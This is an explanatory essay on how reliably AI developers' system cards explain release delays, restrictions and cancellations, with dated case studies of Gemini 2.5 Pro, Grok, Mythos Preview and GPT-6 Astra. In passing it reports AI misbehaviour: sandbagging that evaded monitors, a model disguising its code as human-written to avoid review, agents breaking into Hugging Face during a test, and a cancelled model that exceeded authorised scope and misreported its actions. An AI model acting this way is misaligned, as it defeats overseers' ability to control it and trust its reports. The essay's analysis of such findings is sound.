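# How far AI developers' system cards can be trusted on why releases changed

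## What system cards are and what they can show

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its models, usually on the day the model comes out. It covers what the model can do, which risks the developer tested for, how the tests went and which safeguards the developer added. OpenAI and Anthropic use this name. Google DeepMind calls its version a "model card", the older term, which often means a shorter document.

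A developer may change its plans for a model by delaying its release for a month, offering it only to a few customers, or withdrawing it after launch. Outsiders who want to know why usually have to start from the system card, because developers publish little else about how they make these decisions. How much outsiders can learn from the card depends on what kind of document it is and who writes it.

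### From one page to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a record of one or two pages that developers would attach to each trained model they release. Mitchell and colleagues were worried about bias, because commercial face recognition systems had gone into use while working badly on darker-skinned women, and the people affected were the ones who discovered the problem. The proposed card has nine sections, including basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats, and it calls for separate results for each group of people. The paper includes two sample cards. The one for a smile detector showed that the smiles the software detected were false much more often for older men than for other groups.

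None of the nine sections covers the decision to release. Mitchell and colleagues assumed that a careful review would weigh benefits against risks before a card came out.

A model card describes one trained model, but most products contain more than that. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* announced a prototype meant to cover the rest. Its early example was the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed (Samadi 2026, *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*). OpenAI used the name "system card" for documents on its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and on GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed, according to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI reported that more than fifty experts had helped test the model, and warned that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. In the 2024 GPT-4o card,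 it also scored the model against set risk levels and tied deployment to the score, which made the card a document about release decisions, unlike the 2018 model card proposal.

Cards also got long. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His review that September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, treated 200-plus pages as routine.

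System cards have no standard format. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names across the documents for five leading models and 100 more cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. So a reader who cannot find a topic in a card has to check whether the developer left it out or put it under another heading.

### Inside a current card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, is a fairly typical example. Fable 5 is available to the general public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to vetted partners. The card opens with a change log (a dated list of edits since publication) and a summary. It then has chapters on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, on hacking ability, on harmful requests, and on attacks against the model while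 it works as an agent. The longest chapter, at nearly 120 pages, is about alignment, meaning roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Most of the rest covers the model's possible welfare and its benchmark scores.

Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests. Outside testers ran others, including METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. After Anthropic's experts have written up their findings and colleagues have commented, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the results mean for its assessment of risk. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety advisory group reviews the reports and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. At both companies, most of the testers work for the same employer as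 the people who judge the results and the people who write the card.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The rules behind those judgements come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on the safeguards it requires at each level of model ability. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) lists the usual components of these frameworks, including conditions for halting a deployment and, most important here, capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

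Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. For models at that level, Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous exchanges in real time, controls who can be exempted from the filters, and secures the models against theft.

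Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. In the June card, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1, and treats the model as if it does. It judges that the model falls short of the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and the replacement of world-leading specialists, but describes that judgment as much less clear than for earlier models. It still added new biology filters to Fable 5. So a new safeguard does not show that a model crossed a threshold, and a statement that a model stayed below one may rest on a close judgment.

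### What developers promised to publish

Publishing reports of this kind started as a matter of choice and then became a matter of public promises. On July 21, 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House; the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), issued that September, companies undertake to publish reports for all significant new public releases within scope, and to include the safety evaluations they carried out. (Google's timing with Gemini 2.5 Pro later put this promise in dispute.)

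The second set dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the UK government announced sixteen signatories, including Chinese and Emirati organisations. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and to be transparent with the public. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an exception to public transparency for information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories also promised public updates explaining any change in their approach and the reasons for it.

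These promises do not cover decisions about whether and when to release a particular model. The White House commitment applies to public releases, so a company need not report on a model it cancels. The Seoul clause about giving reasons concerns changes in a company's general approach to safety. A company could keep both commitments and never explain why a particular launch was delayed by a month. California and the EU have since added legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) says its practices align with them.

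### What was measured, what was decided, and why

A release change is any departure from a planned or existing release. There are five kinds:

- **Delay.** The developer puts off a planned launch.
- **Restricted access.** Only some customers get the model, or some of its abilities. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
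- **Added safeguard.** The developer releases the model with a new protection, such as Fable 5's biology filters.
- **Withdrawal.** The developer takes back a model already in use. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page kept by a software company.
- **Cancellation.** The model never comes out, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

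About any of these a developer can make three sorts of claim in a card, and they need different evidence.

Some claims in a system card report what the developer measured. For example, Anthropic had teams of biologists and language-model experts use Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Details of the method would support or undermine that result, such as how many people took part, who graded them and which version of the model they had. An outside group with access to the model could repeat the exercise.

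A developer's *decisions* often have effects that outsiders can observe. Anthropic states that when one of Fable 5's new filters triggers in its own apps, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Any subscriber can check this by asking a question about advanced virology. But a card can omit a decision entirely. On June 25, thirteen days after suspending Fable 5, Anthropic added an entry to the card's change log that corrected a risk description, a broken link and a note on one benchmark, but did not mention the suspension. The notice of suspension was on the launch announcement.

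It is much harder to check *why* the developer made its decision. Minutes and messages from the time would help, as would a record of what the company did on other occasions when safety and profit conflicted, but system cards include little of this. Samadi similarly complains in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that when the steps from test to safety claim to safeguard are incomplete, readers get a summary of the company's judgement that they can only partly trace to the record of the decision.

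An accurate description of a safeguard can still leave the developer's motive uncertain, as one of Fable 5's safeguards shows. Anthropic added filters against using the model to develop other frontier language models, for instance to build training systems for them. It says it is concerned about speeding up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards. That may well be the real reason, and Anthropic had voiced the same concern in a risk report in February, months before the launch, which makes it more credible. But a company concerned only about its rivals would want the same filters, and Anthropic notes in the same passage that its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude.

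### How much a stated reason is worth

There is a good case for taking system cards seriously, because developers use them to report unflattering findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for catching misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and that under adversarial testing the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI later corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic describes the model trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review, and admits that a determined state might have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities. Such statements are specific enough to be proved wrong, and METR and AISI test some of the same models, so a developer that published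 false results would run a real risk of embarrassment.

There are equally good reasons to distrust system cards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries, and that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The developer chooses the tests, writes the summary and decides which bad results to publish, and admitting a few minor problems can make the good results more believable. Mamirov and colleagues point out that detailed disclosure costs money and may help competitors, while an incomplete card brings little penalty. Mitchell and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever makes it, and they thought it unlikely that standards would soon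 be strict enough to prevent misleading results, intentional or not.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different claims. The checkable details are largely about what the developer measured. The incentive to make a good impression most distorts the developer's explanation of why a release changed, which hardly anyone outside the company can contradict.

The likelihood ratio measures that difference. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. Suppose a company delays a model and cites safety, and the rival explanation is that it lacks the computing power to serve its customers. To use invented figures, a company with a real safety problem might cite safety 95 times in 100, and a company short of computing power might do so 90 times in 100, since safety sounds better than bad planning.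 The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a reader who started at 50% for the safety explanation ends at about 51%. The company may be sincere, but its statement cannot show that, because it would probably have said the same thing if it were short of computing power.

The company might also name a test that the model failed, and an outside tester might have recorded the same failure before the delay. Perhaps that would happen 60 times in 100 if safety were the real reason for the delay and 10 times in 100 if it were not. The ratio is 6, so the same reader would go from 50% to about 86% confident that safety was the real reason. The reader still couldn't be certain, because a company that is short of computing power could also have a failed safety test on file.

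## Establishing when a card appeared and what was later changed

Anyone asking why a release changed first needs a list of dates, since a test run in May cannot have caused a launch delay in March. Outsiders can check many of these dates against reporters', customers' and resellers' own records of when a model came out.

### Which dates to write down

Six kinds of date matter for each model:

- the day the developer's own staff started using it
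- the day the first outside partners or selected customers got it
- the day the public could first use it, even if the developer called it a "preview" or an "experiment"
- the day of general release, when the developer declares the product finished
- the day the first card appeared
- the day of every later revision to the card

Developers often mention the first two only in passing, weeks afterwards. Sources give different answers for the others, even though they look simple. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for a model from Elon Musk's AI company, is dated April 7, 2026. OpenRouter's *xAI* (2026), a listing on a marketplace for AI models, gives the release date as March 31, while Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives April 14. The card therefore came a week after the release date in the first listing and a week before the one in the second. In the card, xAI mentions that people could already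 use the model in its consumer apps. Whether the public had a model without a card depends on the earliest date it was publicly available.

The date on the card needs checking too. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has "Last updated: August 20, 2025" on its first page. Nine days later, TIME reported that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have finished it on August 20 and put it online later. "Last updated" could also mean that there was an earlier version. The printed date can't settle when the card first appeared, but an archived copy of xAI's website from that week might.

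Readers should save every version of a card they find, because a developer can replace the file and keep the same web address. Google did this with its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* shows what Google added by linking to copies that the Internet Archive captured on April 17 and May 2, 2025.

Comparing two versions of a card can reveal changes that are easy to miss. The first version of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is dated July 14. SpaceXAI issued a revision on July 20 that gives the new date but lists no change log in its table of contents. In the first version, Grok 4.5 led the CyberGym test of hacking ability with 80.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which refused the tasks and scored 0.0%. In the revision, Opus has 78.1%, a score SpaceXAI took from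 Anthropic's documents, and two newly added models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, score higher than Grok. Grok's score stayed the same, but its rank fell from first of three models to third of six.

Another change looks like a mistake. On DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions through multi-step research, Grok's reported score fell from 85.3% to 38.4% and Opus's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures exactly match the two models' scores on an unrelated database test on the previous page, so somebody probably pasted in the wrong numbers. A company could just as easily revise a passage about a release decision, though none of these changes explains why SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 when it did.

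A card's results may also come from a different version of the model than the one released, because developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company tested that model's willingness to help with abuse on the final checkpoint, but its dangerous abilities on a "near-release" one. With Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot and ran most of its own tests on the final version. xAI may have fixed problems the outside testers found before launch, or later training may have introduced problems they could not have seen.

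A late card may also describe safeguards that the first users didn't have. xAI credits much of Grok 4's good behaviour to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. But xAI describes the prompt as it stood when it wrote the card, so readers can learn little from that description about what protected users when Grok 4 came out in July.

### Why explanations written afterwards are weaker

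Suppose a company delays a model in June, then says in an August system card that it did so because a safety test in May went badly. By August the company knows how the public took the delay and what its competitors have done since. It can also search hundreds of test results for one that would justify the delay, and a large model will nearly always have at least one bad result. The company could therefore give this explanation whether or not the test drove the decision, so the explanation is weak evidence that it did (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

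The same result is much stronger evidence if the company published it in May, because the company could not have picked it to fit the delay unless it was already planning one. A rule announced in advance, such as a promise to hold back any model that fails a certain test, is stronger evidence still, because readers can predict the delay and see whether it happens.

The relevant date is when the company wrote down its reasons, but outsiders learn only when it published them. A launch-day card may draw on memos from weeks earlier, or the company may have drafted the explanation the night before. Without the memos, it is safest to use the publication date.

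Late publication matters less for measurements. If a developer names the checkpoint and describes the method, a score published in August is about as informative as the same score published in May, though it can't have influenced anyone outside the company before August.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, date by date

The late card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is unusually well documented because reporters started asking about it within days. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) covered the missing card for Fortune on April 9, and *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) described the card that appeared a week later. Google's own sources include the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and two posts about the general release, *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) and *Gemini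 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025). TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, covered the row in August.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, without a card | PauseAI |
| April 2 | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" | Nolan and Kahn |
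| April 3 | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no card because the release is experimental | TIME |
| April 16 | First card, 22 days after release: six pages, with no mention of outside testing | Kahn and Nolan; PauseAI |
| April 28 | Google adds detailed test results and mentions outside testers without naming them | TIME |
| May 9 | Google revises the card to cover a second version of the model | Google |
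| June 17 | General release; the announcement links to a technical report | Doshi |
| August 29 | Sixty UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its promises; Google's account of when AISI got the model becomes public | TIME |

Press reports disagree on some details. Fortune reported that the first card had six pages and TIME reported eight, perhaps because the reporters had different versions. Nolan dates the longer technical report to late June, months after the full release. But Doshi's post announcing the general release links to a technical report, so the two probably came out together, unless Google added the link later. TIME and Nolan also date the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.

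The May revision shows why versions matter. In April, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" meant the model Google had released in March. In May, Google renamed that model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and used the Preview name for a new version, 05-06. Google explains the switch in a footnote, but a reader who finds the Preview name quoted elsewhere needs the date of the quotation to tell which model it refers to.

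The two versions did not go through the same tests, either. For the new one, Google repeated only some of its hacking tests. In the columns for weapons, AI research and deceptive behaviour, it put "N/A" and relied on the March results. According to Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, the finished June product was the same as a third version, from June 5. Anyone using the May card to judge the June product would therefore be relying, for weapons, on tests of a model two versions older.

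Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25. In April it did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether AISI had tested the model. In August it told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and three firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI got it only after that release. AISI's findings therefore had no part in the March decision. They could have influenced the general release in June, but TIME gives no exact date for AISI's access and no dates at all for the three firms.

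Google also said in August that its models go through rigorous checks "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The statement is accurate, but most people would take it to mean that the checks came before the model's release.

### Google's defence

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said in April that the company releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and publishes a card when the model goes into production. She said that Google had already run its safety tests. A spokesperson said these included "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations". Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report once per model family, when the final version became generally available.

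This makes some sense, because Google produced three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in under three months, and a long report on each would have gone out of date quickly. Google also kept to its own timetable. It published a card two months before the general release and a technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with sections on dangerous abilities and outside testing.

The word "limited" is harder to accept, because within days of the launch Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and announced that it wanted more people to have it "asap". The White House commitment applies to models beyond the state of the art, and Google was advertising this one as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins". The commitment would mean little if a company could avoid it by labeling such a model "experimental".

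Google didn't spell out its better argument, which is that the passages its critics quote from the White House and Seoul commitments contain no deadline. Google promised to publish a report, and it did. A card that comes three weeks after release is useless to people who relied on the model during those weeks, but keeping a promise poorly is not quite the same as breaking it. Even PauseAI claims only that the late card violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

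PauseAI's complaint about outside testers is stronger, and the evidence for a breach is good. At Seoul, Google promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and others take part in assessing its models, so even a plain "no" would have met the commitment. Reporters asked about AISI's role, but Google neither confirmed nor denied it until August. The Seoul exception for dangerous or commercially sensitive information is unlikely to cover the name of a government tester.

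It is unclear what Google had tested by March 25. In the Google card, "assurance evaluations" mainly check the model's behaviour against content rules, such as those on hate speech and child safety. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, have their own chapter. Google's April statement mentioned the assurance evaluations but did not specifically mention the dangerous-ability tests. Google also explains in the card that its results for Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 would not reach its capability thresholds. By that reasoning, Google could have launched 2.5 before finishing the dangerous-ability tests.

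When Google did run those tests, the March version set off an early-warning alert for help with cyberattacks but stayed below the threshold itself. The card doesn't give the date of the test. Either Google ran it after the launch, and the public was using the model before Google knew about the alert, or Google ran it before the launch and kept the result to itself for about a month.

### Other late and missing cards in 2025

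OpenAI took as long as Google to publish a system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. By TIME's count, the card came out 22 days after the tool's launch in February 2025. Like Google, OpenAI said it had done rigorous safety testing.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which did have a card. Both statements can be true, and the White House commitment didn't cover GPT-4.1 if it was behind the state of the art. But OpenAI had judged GPT-4o to be below the level at which it would be unsafe to release, and without a card, nobody outside the company could tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 was also below that level.

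xAI was the slowest of the companies that did produce something. Grok 4 came out on July 9, 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its catalogue of models. Eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no card. If the August 20 date is right, the wait was 42 days, and if TIME is right it was over seven weeks. xAI doesn't mention the delay in the card, let alone explain it.

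### Which developers were still late in 2026

By 2026 the problem was mostly xAI's. The company launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), and the trade-news site Forkast complained that it came with no card or safety benchmarks. The card is dated six days after the launch. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), published the next day, called it the second release in a row without a model card. That was wrong about Grok 4.5, whose card had been out for a month. The article appeared too soon after Grok 4.6's launch to show whether that model got a card later.

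OpenAI and Anthropic did better. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first, at the US government's request, and then to the public on July 9, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Forkast contrasted its detailed system card with the lack of one for Grok 4.5, and noted that Anthropic had published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2. (OpenAI has also revised its GPT-6 Astra card since publishing it, so there too the version matters.)

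Google's timing improved, with one disputed exception. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) linked to the Gemini 3 Pro card on the day of that model's release. But on February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, which then scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests and found Deep Think safe to launch.

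A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, so people used a model for seven days before it had a card. The jump in the score makes this inference plausible, but it conflicts with what Google told the group.

Counting late cards misses products that never get one. Many companies now sell AI agents, which combine a model with tools and memory so it can carry out tasks on its own. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that an index of such agents found only four with their own system card. Developers mostly rely on the underlying model's card, even if the agent behaves differently.

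### Mythos Preview and the meaning of "deployment"

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and published the system card and a separate risk assessment the same day. It may still have been late, because it offered the model only to selected organisations and people disagree about when the model counted as deployed.

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy contains two relevant rules. If Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. If a model that only Anthropic's staff use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, Anthropic must publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that it does.

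*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, compares these rules with the dates. Anthropic's staff had the model from February 24. By April 7, many of the launch partners, a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had been using it for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations but did not say when.

The post treats the early partner access as the clearer violation. Anthropic's system card cites the rule on public deployment to explain its risk discussion, which suggests that Anthropic regarded the limited April release as public. If giving 40 chosen organisations access is public deployment, it is hard to see why giving access to some of the world's largest technology companies is not. The post adds that these partners would be about the worst place for a misaligned model to end up, because so much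 of the internet depends on them.

One commenter replied that "public" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, which they couldn't. Anthropic might have copied the paragraph from an older card, or written it when it was planning a wider release. Another commenter was less forgiving, complaining that Anthropic often implies it will do something and then, when it doesn't, points out that it never technically promised.

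Whether Anthropic met the 30-day rule is less clear. Counted from February 24, the deadline was March 25, and Anthropic missed it by 13 days. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic "determines" that the model poses significant extra risk, and the policy sets no date for that determination. If Anthropic made it on March 9 or later, April 7 was in time. Anthropic may also never have made the determination. It rated the risk from the model acting against its developers' wishes as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as significant. The post includes an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, which argued that the rule is about the increase in risk over earlier models, so a low overall risk doesn't exempt Anthropic. The post's human writer thought this too confident.

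Anthropic reworded the rule on April 2, five days before the announcement, so anyone who checks the dispute against the newer policy will be reading the wrong text.

The UK lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible. By that definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its card, while Anthropic had still not deployed Mythos Preview by April 7. If any access outside the company counts, Anthropic was several weeks late. The broader definition makes more sense for a rule about risk, because a model can also do damage at a partner company. But Anthropic did not define the term, so the charge that it was late is plausible but not proved.

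### What a late or missing card proves

If a promise sets a deadline, dates alone can prove that it was broken, whatever the reason. Under the Seoul commitments, xAI gave itself a deadline for a full safety framework and, as Gallagher records, published one six months late. If a promise has no deadline, like Google's, the dates show how long people waited, but whether that was too long is open to argument.

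The 22-day delay before the first Gemini card appeared does not show that Google skipped testing. When the card came out, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, told followers that Google seemed not to have finished its safety tests before the release. He also suggested, as Kahn and Nolan report, that Google might have finished the tests and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all users had the model. Slow writing or a long legal review could also have caused the delay.

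Suppose, using invented figures, that companies publish their cards late 90% of the time when their tests are unfinished and 30% of the time when the tests are finished. A late card then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of unfinished tests from 20% to about 43%. That justifies asking questions but is well short of proof. Dated test records would be much better evidence, as would statements from outside testers about when they received the model. The public learned from Google's eventual admission that AISI had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, and nobody could have worked that out from the late card.

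## Finding the stated reason for a release decision

Once the dates are in order, a reader can write down the reason the developer gave. Developers scatter their reasons across system cards, blog posts, essays and interviews, and a reader who already knows what happened next will tend to see a clearer explanation than the company gave. It helps to use a coding sheet, social scientists' term for a list of questions asked about every case, and to write down the answers before deciding what to believe.

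### Five questions

1. Did anyone give a reason at all? "We are starting with a small group of partners" describes a release change but doesn't explain it.
2. Does the reason name a rule, a test result or an incident? Outsiders can look up a rule, ask for a score or talk to the victims of an incident. They can do nothing with "safety concerns".
3. Does it say what would have happened otherwise? The answer might be a launch date the company gave up or a group of customers it left out. Without an answer, nobody can tell how much the decision changed.
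4. Who decided? The person who explains a decision to the press may not have made it.
5. Where did the explanation appear? It could be in a card, an essay, an interview or a government order.

The answers should only quote what the company or government stated and give the date of the statement. Checking whether the statement is true comes later.

The fifth question is included because these sources have different strengths and weaknesses. A card stays on the developer's website, where readers can compare versions. A reporter chooses which sentences from an interview to print, and most people then read them second-hand. A chief executive usually writes an essay to argue for something, and is tempted to choose the reason that suits the argument. A government order has legal force, and the government would soon respond to a company that invented one.

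A system card can explain a release decision well in a few lines. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it limited the initial release on June 26 because the US government asked it to, after OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities. OpenAI adds that it believes in broad access and planned a general release within weeks, which also answers the third question. So a developer can name an outside cause in a card when it wants to.

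### GPT-6 Astra: a rule and an incident

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a long list of new safeguards and two reasons for them.

One reason for the release decision is a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards, both during development and before release, for a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two conditions, either of which puts a model at that level. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal. In one assessment, Astra linked several flaws in a hardened browser so that opening a single file let it run commands on the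 underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

The other reason is an incident earlier that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI states that Astra was not involved.

The summary gives only the first reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which repeats the opening of the card almost word for word, links the new protections to the Critical threshold and doesn't mention Hugging Face. The card mentions the incident later, in a section on how OpenAI's own staff use the model.

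Dates help to separate the two reasons. According to the card, OpenAI put strict controls on training and testing after the incident. "Soon after", it decided that Astra might reach the Critical level and strengthened its safeguards again. The first round therefore came from the incident. It included a two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, during which OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. The second round, which OpenAI links to the threshold, included encryption of Astra's checkpoints, alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, and a period of restricted use inside the company. But the card gives no date for "soon after", and people who had just dealt with a break-in probably had it in mind when they wrote the second set of controls.

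Readers can also check which danger each safeguard addresses. The Hugging Face incident involved no malicious customer, because the agents were working on a test that OpenAI had set them. So the incident can't explain why OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests, set stricter limits for accounts it rates as high-risk, or kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The threshold explains all three. Either the incident or the threshold could explain the monitoring for unauthorised actions, since OpenAI reads its framework as covering both people who misuse the model and a model that does damage on its own.

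OpenAI also tested its product safeguards retrospectively and believes that the ones in place at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the incident was a reason to fix training and testing, but by itself gave OpenAI little reason to strengthen the safeguards on products it was already selling. OpenAI ran this test itself and has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the result agrees with the other two checks: the stated cause of most of the launch safeguards is the rule, the stated cause of the training pause is the incident, and both contributed to the monitoring.

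One trace of the incident did reach the launch. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and turned them into a trap, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. On September 9 it revised the card to clarify how this test related to the incident and to Astra's training, so a reader who saved the September 3 version has a less complete account. (How well Astra really behaves is a matter for outside tests.)

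OpenAI only partly answers the third question. It writes that it delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks, but gives no original launch date, so outsiders can't work out how late Astra was. It says it restarted a large training run on August 28, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so it would be a mistake to measure the launch delay from that date.

In OpenAI's favour, it publicly gave hacking as its reason for the slowdown before the launch, when it didn't yet know how customers would receive the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described the slowdown at the time as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking.

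### GPT-6.1 Astra: a reason that makes a prediction

On September 28, less than four weeks after that launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help.

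Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions properly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the combination potentially dangerous. A model that exceeds its instructions does more harm if it also misleads people about what it did.

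This is a good explanation by the coding sheet's standards, because it names two kinds of test and the October date shows what would have happened otherwise. The answer to "who decided?" is vaguer, because no one has said which people inside OpenAI made the choice. Jain explained the decision, and Jackson describes it as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI appears to have made it without a government telling it to.

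The explanation also looks better supported than it is, because several articles repeat the same report. Gangwar, Kanchwala, Jackson and The News International all pass on the Journal's reporting. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relies on the New York Times instead, so there are two original reports. Each further article that repeats them adds almost no evidence for the stated reason, because it would have appeared whether or not that reason was true.

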